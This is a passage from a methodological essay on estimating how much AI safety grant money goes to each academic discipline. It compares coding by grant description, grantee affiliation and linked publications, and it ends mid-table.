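Some people's work is too varied for any single degree to describe. FHI's Stuart Armstrong co-wrote papers on interrupting AI systems, races between AI developers and spreading life between galaxies. Others take jobs that hardly use their degree. Carrick Flynn arrived at FHI with a law degree from Yale and volunteered for what Bostrom called "the lowest-level office tasks". Counting him as research staff at that point and coding him by his degree would have made it appear that FHI was doing some legal scholarship.

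It helps to record the researcher's current field, based on their job title and recent work, in a separate column from their degree. The analyst can then report how much money went to people who had changed fields and which fields they had left.

### Fellowships and prizes

The named grantee of a fellowship grant often chooses or trains the researchers but does little of the research. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Pivotal Research £686,000 for fellowships that guide students in researching global catastrophic risks. A coder can learn little about what the fellows study from the degrees of Pivotal's staff.

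The Future of Humanity Institute offered up to six doctoral scholarships for 2021/22 and invited applicants from computer science, economics, international relations and other fields. Sandberg reports that its scholars over the years studied subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. A coder who classified the scholarships by the institute's department would count them all as philosophy, including one held by a zoology student.

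If the fellows' names are public, the coder can classify each fellow by their current degree programme, or by their highest degree if they have finished studying, and divide the stipends accordingly. The cost of running the programme stays under field-building, as does the whole grant if the names aren't public.

Prizes are harder to code because the funder may announce the money before the winners are known. For a grant such as Open Philanthropy's for hackathon prizes, the coder should enter "cannot tell" until the organisers announce the winners, then divide each prize among the members of the winning team. A prize may also reward work already done, in which case the coding shows which community got the money but not what research it made possible.

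### What affiliation measures better than text

Despite these problems, a grantee's affiliation is better evidence than the grant description of which academic communities receive money. A description might show that a grant pays for conceptual work on AI risk, but not whether a philosophy department can use it to hire someone or support a student.

FHI's department affected its hiring and spending. Sandberg writes that some early hires had to produce work that outside faculty members on the appointment panels could understand. From 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg worked at FHI and says his account isn't unbiased, but the faculty plainly had considerable control over money that mostly didn't pay for philosophy.

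A survey of AI safety researchers' degrees would be a useful check on the staff lists, but there doesn't seem to be one from 2025 or 2026 with a representative sample. The closest substitute is the headcount in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which uses a list of organisations to estimate that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work. These categories aren't disciplines, and the list was incomplete, since a reader pointed out organisations that its author had not known about.

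A survey could still start from such a list. If 200 randomly chosen researchers answered and ten had philosophy degrees, philosophy's share of the field would probably be between 3 and 9 percent. The result could differ from a grant tally even if both were accurate, because the survey would count people while the tally counts dollars, and AI companies pay many safety researchers who never receive a grant.

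## Coding grants from the papers they produced

Once the researchers on a grant have published, a coder can read what they did instead of what they planned to do. Papers contain far more text than grant descriptions, and the journals and conferences where they appear show who reads the work. But it is hard to find out which papers came from which grant.

### From acknowledgements to databases

Most links between grants and papers begin in a paper's acknowledgements, where the authors thank their funders. *Funding Covid-19 research* (2022) describes how publishers send this information to Crossref, a nonprofit that collects their data on papers. Publishers either ask authors who funded the work when they submit a paper or extract the answer from the acknowledgements. OpenAlex draws on Crossref's records and has begun to add funders' own grant lists and the full text of articles.

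OpenAlex links a paper to a specific grant where it can, and otherwise only to the funder (OpenAlex, *Opening your research funding data*). An analyst needs the specific grant for a tally, because a paper linked only to a funder has no dollar amount. Crossref introduced permanent identifiers for grants in 2019, and funders have registered more than 200,000 grants. An analyst should search for funders' identifiers from both the Open Funder Registry and the newer Research Organization Registry (ROR), since ROR (2023) encouraged users of the older registry to switch.

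Many links are missing. *Leveraging the Global Research Infrastructure to Characterize the Impact of National Science* (2025) found that, on average, less than 25 percent of the journal articles in Crossref had funding data. That figure doesn't show how many links are missing, because nobody knows how many of the articles had a funder in the first place. De Jonge and Kramer (2022), in *The availability and completeness of open funder metadata*, got around this by starting with 5,004 publications that researchers had reported as results of funding from the Dutch Research Council (NWO). Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, then looked up the same publications in OpenAlex, and Kramer (2026), in *Open funding metadata*, did so in OpenAIRE, another open database:

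| Database | Publications with any funding information |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 83.1% |
| Dimensions | 81.1% |
| Scopus | 78.1% |
| OpenAlex | 78.0% |
| Crossref | 67% |
| OpenAIRE | 61.0% |

The OpenAlex and OpenAIRE figures date from early 2026 and the rest from the original study, so the other databases may have improved since. The percentages also include publications whose records list only another funder. In Crossref, 53 percent of the publications had records that listed NWO and 45 percent had its correct identifier, so a search by identifier would have missed more than half of the publications.

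Some kinds of paper are more likely to be missing than others. OpenAlex had mined the text of 78 percent of the articles that were free on publishers' websites, 7 percent of those that were free only in a repository, and none of those behind a paywall. If the same holds for AI safety, OpenAlex will lack funding data for many papers that exist only as preprints. *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (2016) reports that Web of Science had collected acknowledgements in the sciences since 2008 and in the social sciences since 2015, but not for its arts and humanities index. That may have changed, but an analyst who used such data for older grants could find almost no philosophy papers, however many the grants had paid for.

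Some links between grants and papers are missing from the papers themselves, because authors don't always name their funders. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) cites a finding that researchers funded by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council acknowledged the funding in only 75 percent of their papers.

### Open Philanthropy's name in the records

These databases probably cover private foundations less well than national research councils. Kramer lists the funders that supply grant records directly to OpenAlex, and nearly all are government agencies. The two large charities on the list are Wellcome and the Gates Foundation. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on it, so OpenAlex has to recognise their names in the papers or in Crossref's records. OpenAlex's *Funders* warns that the database may fail to match a funder's name in free text,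 hold two records for the same funder, or have no record of a small one.

Matching papers to Open Philanthropy by name is difficult because it is now called Coefficient Giving. A 2019 paper on the natural rate of human extinction thanked the "Open Philanthropy Project", while *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) thanked "Coefficient Giving (formerly known as Open Philanthropy)". A search for "Coefficient Giving" alone would find the second paper and miss the first.

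Neither acknowledgement includes a grant number. The extinction paper came partly from the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received several Open Philanthropy grants by then, so a coder can't tell which of them, if any, paid for it. *Author Correction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) added a funder the paper had omitted, the European Research Council, with a grant number, but still gave no numbers for the two private donors. Neil Thompson of MIT, who co-wrote the AI risk repository, may have led the two MIT grants from Open Philanthropy described earlier. Either grant could have supported the paper, but the acknowledgement doesn't show whether either did.

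An analyst should search for all the funder's names, including Good Ventures, then read each acknowledgement and look for a grant whose people, dates and topic match. If several grants fit, the analyst should list the paper separately as work the funder supported, without assigning it a dollar amount.

Coding grants from the papers they produced takes time, but it can work for a private foundation. A writer for OpenAlex who had once worked for the Tula Foundation, a Canadian funder, assembled 1,496 works connected to the foundation and its Hakai Institute. These works also acknowledged more than 500 other funders. The metadata rarely shows how much each funder contributed. *Funding Analysis and Grant-to-Publication Linkage* points out that a major project grant and a minor travel grant look identical in it.

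### Grantees' own lists

Grantees often publish better lists of their papers than the databases do. Open Philanthropy gave $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports eighteen original papers "soon to be published", several workshops and a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Its page on one fellow, *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, lists an article in the journal *AI & Society*, another paper with no journal named, the special issue and an opinion piece for ABC News.

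The papers suggest philosophy, but the workshop and prizes were for computer science or field-building and have no papers on the list. A coder who looked only at the papers would therefore count the full $1,433,000 as philosophy funding. It's better to code the fellowship from its papers and the rest from the grant description.

The coder also has to check what became of each paper the list calls "soon to be published", because the page may be out of date. The fellows released early versions on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, and a draft's title can change before it reaches a journal. An author's name alone doesn't show which work belongs to the grant, since Kirk-Giannini posted both a draft for the fellowship and an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on the same site.

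### Label the journal or the paper?

The quickest way to code a paper is to give it the discipline of its journal or conference. Australian and New Zealand research agencies maintain a list that assigns Fields of Research codes to journals, so coders don't have to classify every journal themselves. This method measures readership fairly well when the journal is specialised. For example, *What is AI safety?* (2025), a conceptual paper about which harms the field should cover, appeared in *Philosophical Studies* and would count as philosophy.

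Journals can be misleading about method, though. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which suggests applied ethics, but most of the departments listed on it are in computing or engineering and only one covers philosophy. Conferences cause the opposite error, since a purely conceptual argument presented by a philosopher at NeurIPS would count as computer science.

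Some journals don't identify a discipline. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem about computation to argue that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It comes from a computer science department but appeared in *Scientific Reports*, which covers all the sciences. Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein are both philosophers, but their article appeared in *AI & Society*, and neither "AI" nor "society" is a discipline.

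Labelling the papers themselves avoids this, but the coder still has to choose between subject and method. Reasonable labels would be:

| Paper | By journal | By subject | By method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What is AI safety?* | Philosophy | Computer science | Philosophy |
| Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues | Philosophy | Computer science | Philosophy or a social science |
| Melo and colleagues | None | Computer science | Mathematics |
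| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | None | Computer science | Philosophy |

A tally by subject would count all four papers as computer science. A paper's archive, like its journal, can be a misleading guide to its discipline. The *artificial intelligence safety* section of PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, includes a paper that surveys examples of AI systems deceiving people. Its presence there shows that philosophers may read it, but much of its evidence comes from experiments on software.

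Dimensions labels each paper separately, partly because it also covers grants and patents, which have no journal. *Recategorising research* explains how Dimensions' developers trained the software. They assigned the codes of each hand-coded Australian grant to the papers that acknowledged it, producing almost 440,000 pairs of papers and codes. They then removed doubtful pairs by checking whether papers with the same code often fell into the same cluster of related research.

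The developers needed the filter because papers don't always belong to the same field as the grant that funded them, and they admitted that the exceptions were too common to ignore. Coding a grant from its papers reverses the inference but still assumes that the fields match, so it will be wrong in some of the same cases.

The labels depend partly on journals, because the developers added training examples from journals with a field's name in the title, such as the *Journal of Medical Microbiology*. The developers didn't report how accurate the finished labels are, and the software can give one paper several codes. Anyone who uses these labels should check a sample by hand, as with any automated coding.

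### Grants without papers

Many grants never produce anything that a publication database would record. A think tank may publish reports on its own website, and a policy memo may go only to a few officials. Some AI safety researchers mainly write forum posts, which rarely get the permanent identifiers that Crossref uses. Many law reviews edited by American law students don't register their articles either, so these can also be hard to find. A tally based on indexed papers will therefore tend to undercount law and policy research, and will miss some conceptual work.

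Recent grants have no papers yet. Slattery and colleagues started taking experts' suggestions for their repository in May 2024, and the journal article appeared in March 2026. A preprint or website may be available much earlier, but an analyst who relied on journals would have had nothing to code for nearly two years.

Waiting two years for papers to appear excludes most of the money in AI safety. At the end of 2026, a tally limited to grants at least two years old would cover only about 11 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to have committed since the start of 2024. A tally done too early will also overstate computer science's share, because machine learning researchers often post preprints within months, while a philosophy or law review article can take years.

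The analyst should report what fraction of the dollars went to grants with at least one linked paper, and should keep "no papers found" separate from "no research". If 80 percent of the computer science money but only 30 percent of the law money went to grants with linked papers (invented figures), that difference matters more than any error in labelling the papers.

### Why paper counts make poor weights

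When a grant leads to papers in several disciplines, dividing the money by the number of papers favours fields that publish many short papers. Suppose a $1 million grant funds a group of computer scientists and a group of philosophers equally. The computer scientists publish nine conference papers and the philosophers publish one long article. Dividing the grant by papers assigns $900,000 to computer science, although each group received $500,000.

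A budget or a record of staff time is a better source of weights than the papers. If neither exists, the coder can use the papers to see which disciplines were involved, then estimate each discipline's share to the nearest quarter, as the codebook suggests. Counting projects instead of papers also helps, because nine papers about the same experiment then count once. A preprint, a conference paper and a journal article of the same work should always be one entry.

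Papers with several funders need weights too. If a paper acknowledges *k* grants, and there is no better information, each grant gets 1/*k* of it. A discipline's share of a grant is then

*s* = Σ(*w*ᵢ / *k*ᵢ) / Σ(1 / *k*ᵢ)

where the sums run over the grant's papers and *w*ᵢ is the discipline's part of paper *i*. Take a grant with two machine learning papers and one philosophy paper, where one of the machine learning papers also acknowledges a second grant. Philosophy's share is 1 / (1 + ½ + 1), or 40 percent, instead of a third. The formula still treats every paper as equally expensive, so it only corrects for shared funding.

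### Papers on a topic are a different thing

Searching for all the papers on a topic is faster than linking papers to grants, but it doesn't show which papers the grants produced, and even counting the papers on a topic is hard. The LessWrong genealogy of AI safety searched the preprint server arXiv for terms related to 23 research agendas. Its interpretability search originally included the word "interpretability" by itself, which brought in a huge amount of general machine learning research. Narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability", cut the count severalfold, to 657 papers in 2025. A search for "truthfulness" mostly found ordinary research on factual errors by language models, so the genealogy left it out of the field's total.

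Searches can also count the same paper more than once. A paper on constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles, could match the searches for that term, for RLHF and for alignment in general, so adding up the results would count it three times. The writer therefore ran a single combined search that counted each paper once, and found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. These are the figures to use for the size of the whole field.

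Even a small error rate matters because there is so much other machine learning research. Suppose a search covers 100,000 unrelated papers and wrongly includes 2 percent of them. Its specificity (the share of unrelated papers it leaves out) is 98 percent, but it still adds 2,000 false matches, more than half as many as all the safety papers the combined search found for 2025. Keyword searches also miss relevant papers. People worked on agent foundations for years before it had that name, so it hardly appears in the counts before 2024.

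Even a perfect search of arXiv would be a poor way to compare disciplines. The genealogy looked for governance papers in arXiv's "computers and society" category, but most legal scholars and philosophers publish elsewhere. It also grouped its counts by research agenda, so each count may combine several disciplines.

A topic search doesn't show who funded a paper. The number of papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, mainly because companies adopted these methods for their commercial models. The genealogy lists no itemised grants for reward modelling, the agenda that RLHF grew out of. Attributing those 1,777 papers to AI safety donors would credit them with a lot of computer science research they mostly didn't fund. A paper should count towards a grant only if an acknowledgement, the grantee's own list or one of the authors links it to that grant.

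## Computing the shares from ten grants

Once each grant has its labels, a discipline's share is simple to calculate, but the result depends heavily on who assigned the labels. This section illustrates that with ten real grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, for $1.43 million to $1.65 million each and $15,041,292 in total. The grants were selected because they are similar in size and hard to code in different ways. They don't represent Open Philanthropy's portfolio, so the percentages below illustrate only the method.

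| Recipient | Amount | By description | By affiliation | By publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Austin | $1,650,000 | Computer science (theory) | Computer science | Cannot tell |
| UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Law | Law | Cannot tell |
| Stanford University, 2021 | $1,500,000 | Cannot tell | Computer science | Cannot tell |
| UC Berkeley, 2017 | $1,450,016 | Computer science (machine learning) | Computer science | Cannot tell |
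| Center for AI Safety | $1,433,000 | Philosophy | Philosophy (the fellows) | Philosophy (the fellowship only) |
| Hofvarpnir Studios | $1,443,540 | Computing hardware | Computer science (the users) | Cannot tell |
| SERI MATS | $1,538,000 | Field-building | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Apollo Research | $1,535,480 | General support | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Simon Institute | $1,461,194 | General support | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
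| Talos Network | $1,493,840 | General support | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The last column is nearly empty because the funder's descriptions don't name any papers. Filling it would mean searching the acknowledgements in papers, and the three computer science groups would be the easiest place to start.

### How the ten got their labels

The amount of the Texas grant is blank on Open Philanthropy's list, but Good Ventures reports it as $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity. Counting the blank as zero would raise every other grant's share of the money by about 12 percent. The grant could also be labeled mathematics if the work is mostly theorems.

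According to Open Philanthropy, two professors at UCLA planned to hire two fellows for three years to do academic research, publish papers and hold workshops, so the grant counts as research rather than training. It is labeled "law" partly because of the school's name, since "governance and policy issues" would fit several disciplines.

Stanford's entry names no department. Open Philanthropy describes research on "AI safety and alignment" led by Percy Liang but doesn't specify the method. A coder who looks Liang up will find that he is a computer scientist. *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the page for an earlier grant of $1,337,600, includes him among the "top AI researchers" Open Philanthropy hoped to support. This evidence is about Liang, so it belongs in the affiliation column.

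The Berkeley entry is much more specific. In Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan each plan to spend about a fifth of their time, with help from four graduate students, studying robots that misbehave because their objectives are badly specified. Machine learning fits this work better than engineering because Levine and Dragan, in *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, trace the danger to systems that minimise a carelessly written loss function (a numerical score of how badly a system is doing). The label covers only their plan, and they were free to change their focus later.

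The purpose line of Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* mentions only the fellowship, so the fellowship presumably cost more than the workshop and prizes. Center for AI Safety's *About Us* says the center wanted philosophers to clarify the field's "nebulous" concepts, work that is also philosophical in method. The center's page on the fellowship lists both professors of philosophy and machine learning researchers, including Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. A coder should ignore both groups and look at the fellows.

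Steinhardt's lab appears again in Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. Hofvarpnir would build and maintain a computing cluster for the lab, and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI would use it too. Under the codebook, shared hardware has no discipline. Coding by the payee's department wouldn't work here because Hofvarpnir isn't a university. Three years later, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* recorded $2,587,634 for the same lab's computing, paid to the university. A tally by payee would show Berkeley gaining money for computing that the lab had previously received through Hofvarpnir.

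SERI MATS trains alignment researchers, so it counts as field-building, but it could be one grant or several depending on how an analyst splits the records. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* combines three grants for the programme's third cohort. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* lists another $2,047,268 for that cohort through a different charity. Open Philanthropy also gave Conjecture $457,380 for office space and support in London for a cohort that had started in Berkeley.

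Apollo Research's grant was for startup costs. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* says that Apollo planned to study how to evaluate AI models, focusing on interpretability and deception, and to do some governance research. Since Apollo could spend the money on any of this, the grant counts as general support.

The Simon Institute and the Talos Network also received general support. Talos prepares people for careers in European AI policy, according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures writes that the Simon Institute fosters international cooperation on governing frontier AI, while Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* refers to global catastrophic risks and future generations and doesn't mention AI in its account of the institute's work. The code is the same under either description, but a coder might enter "AI governance" as the research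 agenda after reading the first and leave it blank after reading the second.

### The share formula

Let *a*ᵢ be the amount of grant *i*, and *w*ᵢ the part of it that belongs to the discipline, from 0 to 1. For *n* grants,

dollar share = Σ(*a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ) / Σ*a*ᵢ

count share = Σ*w*ᵢ / *n*

Each grant's weights add up to one across all codes, including the codes for money without a discipline, so that the denominator covers the whole portfolio.

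Philosophy is the simplest case because it appears in only one grant. If the Center for AI Safety's whole grant counts as philosophy, the dollar share is $1,433,000 / $15,041,292, or 9.5 percent. If a quarter of the money went to the workshop and prizes, the weight is 0.75 and the share is 7.1 percent. The count shares are 10 and 7.5 percent, close to the dollar shares only because the grants are about the same size.

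Knowing the number of fellows would help in choosing that weight. Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022), in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, offered each fellow $60,000 plus student fees and housing, according to an AI-generated abstract of the announcement. If there were ten fellows (an invented number), their basic grants would have cost $600,000, or 42 percent of the money, before other costs.

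The ten entries contain 14 awards, because the Berkeley entry covers two gifts, the SERI MATS entry three grants and the Talos entry two. Each entry counts once here because the entries don't give separate amounts for the awards.

### The lowest and highest machine learning share

Only the Berkeley grant is clearly machine learning under the codebook. It accounts for 9.6 percent of the money, the lowest machine learning share possible under these rules.

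Another analyst could reasonably want to know how much money supports machine learning in any form, including hardware and training. This broader question changes how five grants count:

| Broader rule | Grant it affects | Added to machine learning's share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lead researcher's field if the description is vague | Stanford | 10.0 points |
| Count hardware under its users' discipline | Hofvarpnir | 9.6 points |
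| Count training under the trainees' discipline | SERI MATS | 10.2 points |
| Code general support from the organisation's stated research | Apollo | 10.2 points |
| Split mixed grants, with a quarter for the workshop and prizes | Center for AI Safety | 2.4 points |

Under the broader rules, machine learning receives 52.0 percent, more than five times its share under the codebook, although the grant descriptions and amounts are the same. The Texas grant is still not counted as machine learning, because complexity theory is a different part of computer science. Computer science as a whole receives 20.6 percent under the codebook and 63.0 percent under the broader rules.

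The 52 percent total is based on counting all of SERI MATS and Apollo as machine learning. If a quarter of Apollo's work was on governance, the total falls to 49.5 percent. Later grants to both organisations would be harder to count entirely as machine learning. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* lists governance among the fields in which MATS offered mentorship, and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* names governance as one of Apollo's main areas by 2024.

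The rules also change how philosophy compares with machine learning:

| Category | Codebook | Broader rules |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 9.6% | 52.0% |
| Other computer science | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Law | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Philosophy | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Political science and public policy | 0% | 19.6% |
| Field-building, hardware and general support | 49.7% | 0% |
| Cannot tell | 10.0% | 0% |

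The two fields receive almost the same amount under the codebook, but machine learning receives seven times as much under the broader rules. Someone could therefore use the table to argue either that funders neglect philosophy or that they don't, depending on which column they cite.

An analyst also has to apply each rule to every grant it covers. If training for alignment researchers counts as machine learning, then training for policy careers counts as political science or public policy. If Apollo's general support is classified by the field of Apollo's research, the Simon Institute's general support has to be classified by the field of its own research. Someone who used the broader rules for the technical grants but dropped Talos and the Simon Institute as "not research" would get a machine learning share of 65 percent, which no consistent set of rules here produces.

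The two columns measure different things, so they aren't a confidence interval, and the truth isn't especially likely to lie in the middle. The first column is a closer measure for the claim that donors pay for machine learning research, and the second for the claim that people who want to work in machine learning have an easier time getting support.

### Adding one $55 million grant

Three of the ten grants (UCLA, the Simon Institute and Talos) concern governance or law, and they account for 29.9 percent of the dollars. This is a share by research agenda rather than by discipline, since only UCLA's grant is clearly for legal scholarship.

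Adding the $55 million grant that founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) raises governance and law to 84.9 percent of the dollars, but their share of the grants rises only from three of ten to four of eleven, or 36 percent. Open Philanthropy explains in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that this grant was large compared with its others up to then, partly because starting a new center takes a long commitment. Machine learning's share of the dollars falls from between 10 and 52 percent to between 2 and 11 percent, although its funding is unchanged.

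CSET's discipline is also hard to determine. The founding team included a data scientist, a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft, and a former chief judge of a military appeals court. The codebook would treat money to launch a think tank as general support, which would reduce law's share as a discipline from 10.2 to 2.2 percent, even though the same grant makes governance look dominant.

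A coder might instead assign a quarter of CSET's grant to computer science because of its data work. That quarter is $13.75 million, more than all the computer science money in the other ten grants, even under the broader rules. Assigning shares in quarters is precise enough for a grant of $1.5 million, but for one this large the analyst should ask for a budget or a staff list.

A standard way to measure this kind of concentration is to square each grant's fraction of the total, add up the squares and divide one by the result. Ten equal grants would give 10. The eleven grants here give 1.6, so they are only slightly more informative about dollar shares than a single grant.

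Readers can remove a large grant themselves if the analyst publishes its size and label. If *s* is the discipline's share, *f* is the large grant's fraction of all the money and *w* is the discipline's weight in that grant, the share without it is

(*s* − *f* × *w*) / (1 − *f*)

For CSET, *f* is 0.785 and *w* is 1, so excluding it lowers the share from 84.9 percent to 29.9 percent. The formula also works for less extreme cases. If a funder gives $1 billion in a year and half goes to one discipline, including all of a $160 million grant, that discipline's share without the grant would be about 40 percent.

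Removing only the largest grant may not be enough, because large grants often go to the same organisation. CSET also received $8 million, which Good Ventures lists as general support, and $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. With all three grants included, governance and law would have 91 percent of the dollars and six of 13 grants. A report on CSET's own site puts its third round of funding at $42 million, not $38.92 million. The difference is twice the size of a typical grant in this example, so anyone using either figure should first find out why they differ.

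### Correcting a share for wrong labels

Besides the debatable labels discussed so far, some labels are wrong. The analyst can correct for these errors if a hand-checked sample shows how often the coder makes them.

The correction needs the coder's specificity (here, the share of non-philosophy grants that the coder leaves out) and sensitivity, which is the share of true philosophy grants that the coder labels as philosophy. The "philosophy" pile contains the true cases the coder found plus the other grants that slipped in:

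observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a model labels 4 percent of a portfolio's grants as philosophy, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98 (all invented figures). The true share is then (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 2.9 percent. In a list of 1,000 grants, about 29 are philosophy, and the model finds about 21 of them. It also mislabels 2 percent of the other 971, or about 19 grants, so nearly half of the 40 grants it labels as philosophy belong to other disciplines.

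For a small discipline, the corrected share depends mostly on specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected philosophy share |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.3% |
| 0.98 | 2.9% |
| 0.97 | 1.5% |
| 0.96 | 0% |

Changing the sensitivity to 0.60 or 0.80 only moves the estimated share to 3.4 or 2.6 percent. At a specificity of 0.95, the formula gives a negative share, so at least one of the inputs is wrong.

Specificity is hard to measure precisely enough for this correction. If two of 100 checked grants from other disciplines are labeled philosophy, the true specificity could be from about 93 to 99.8 percent, and the corrected share from zero to more than 5 percent. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point would require checking about 750 grants. For a portfolio the size of Coefficient Giving's in 2025, it would be quicker to code every grant by hand and skip the correction.

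With several disciplines, the same approach needs a table of how often grants from each true discipline receive each label. One can then solve for all the true shares at once, but the errors grow quickly when the coder often confuses two disciplines or when a discipline has few checked grants.

### The same correction in dollars

For a dollar share, sensitivity and specificity must also be measured in dollars. Sensitivity is then the share of philosophy money that the coder labels as philosophy, and specificity is the share of other money that the coder does not label as philosophy.

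When CSET's grant is added to the ten, the set has ten non-philosophy grants. If a coder mislabels one of them as philosophy, specificity by count is 0.90 whichever grant it is. Specificity by dollars is 0.98 if the mislabeled grant is the Simon Institute's, but 0.20 if it is CSET's. Mislabeling CSET's grant also raises the reported philosophy share of dollars from 2 to 81 percent.

The count figures are not safe to use here because mistakes may be related to grant size and some grants may be very large. Large grants often go to organisations that do several kinds of work, which makes the grants harder to code, and a random check of 100 grants could easily miss the few that account for most of the money.

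In practice, it is better to code the largest grants by hand and use the correction only for the rest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hand-coded grants make up 60 percent of the money, and that philosophy's share is 1 percent of that money and, after correction, 5 percent of the rest. Its total share is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6 percent. An error in the correction affects only 40 percent of the money.

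### Estimates built on a model's labels

Newer methods don't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, starts with the model's share for the whole list, then adds the average difference between human and model labels in a random sample:

estimated share = model's share of the full list + (human share of the sample − model's share of the sample)

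Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "difference estimator". The estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly biased, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right. A poor model does make the estimate less precise.

Suppose people check 200 grants chosen at random from the invented list of 1,000. The model labelled eight of these as philosophy, four of them correctly, and missed two others. Philosophy's share of the sample is therefore 3 percent by the human labels and 4 percent by the model's. The estimate for the full list is 4 + (3 − 4), or 3 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points either way.

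The 200 human labels alone also give 3 percent with a margin of about 2.1 points, so adding the model's labels did not improve the estimate. The model gets half its philosophy labels wrong, even though its overall accuracy is 97 percent. A refined version of the method gives the model's labels less influence when they predict the human labels poorly. In this example it would roughly halve their influence and reduce the margin to about 1.7 points.

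People can get a more precise estimate by choosing which grants to check. If they read all 40 grants that the model labeled philosophy, they learn exactly how many labels are right, in this case 21. They then check 200 of the other 960 for philosophy grants that the model missed. If they find two, there are probably about ten among all 960, which brings the total to 3.1 percent. The margin falls to about 1.2 points, but people have to read 40 more grants. All these margins are rough because they depend on so few philosophy grants.

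For dollar shares, the chance of checking a grant should rise with its size. Design-based supervised learning, another method from 2023, makes this possible by using each grant's known chance of selection. If π*ᵢ* is the chance that people check grant *i*, *m*ᵢ is the model's weight for the discipline and *h*ᵢ is the human one, then

estimated dollar share = [Σ*a*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + Σ*a*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / π*ᵢ*] / Σ*a*ᵢ

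The first sum covers the whole list and the second covers the checked grants. Dividing by π*ᵢ* means that a small grant with a one in ten chance of selection represents ten similar grants. A grant as large as CSET's should always be selected (π*ᵢ* = 1), so that it represents only itself.

All of these methods correct the model's results towards the human coders' labels. If the coders share a mistaken idea of what counts as philosophy, the corrected share will contain the same mistake, and its narrow margin of error can make it look reliable. Kappa between the coders can indicate that their ideas differ, but it can't detect a mistake they share.

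### Why a complete list has no sampling error

Three of the ten grants concern governance, so the governance share of these grants is 30 percent, with no sampling uncertainty. A 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from about 7 to 65 percent, would apply to a larger population if the ten grants had been drawn from it at random, but they were not.

The same is true of a funder's full list for a year. Its shares can still be wrong because of bad labels, disputed rules or unpublished grants, and a sampling interval measures none of these. The interval would also shrink as the list grew, even if every label were biased in the same direction.

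An interval could still help someone predict next year's grants, since a funder's list could be one outcome of a process that might have gone differently with other applicants or staff. But ordinary intervals treat grants as independent draws from a stable process, and some grants depend on earlier decisions. For example, two of Open Philanthropy's later grants to CSET followed from its single decision to found CSET.

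In a bootstrap, the analyst draws grants at random from the list, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the original, and repeats this thousands of times. With the ten grants plus CSET, about 35 percent of the new lists would leave CSET out. Governance and law would have around 30 percent of the dollars in a typical list without CSET and 85 percent or more in most lists with it. An interval covering both groups would mostly contain shares that almost never occur, so it is more informative to report the governance and law share with and without CSET.

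## What the published tallies show

Nobody seems to have published a tally of AI safety grants by academic discipline. The studies that classify research by discipline cover government grants and academic papers, while the people who count AI safety funding sort it by research agenda, cause area or type of work. Their tallies can still be used to narrow down some disciplines' shares, since an agenda such as interpretability falls almost entirely within computer science.

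Four of these tallies cover enough money to be useful. The oldest is the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In October 2024, a user of the forum LessWrong sorted Open Philanthropy's technical grants for that year. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum later sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants. The newest is the LessWrong genealogy of AI safety.

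| Tally | Money covered | Type of label | Evidence for the labels |
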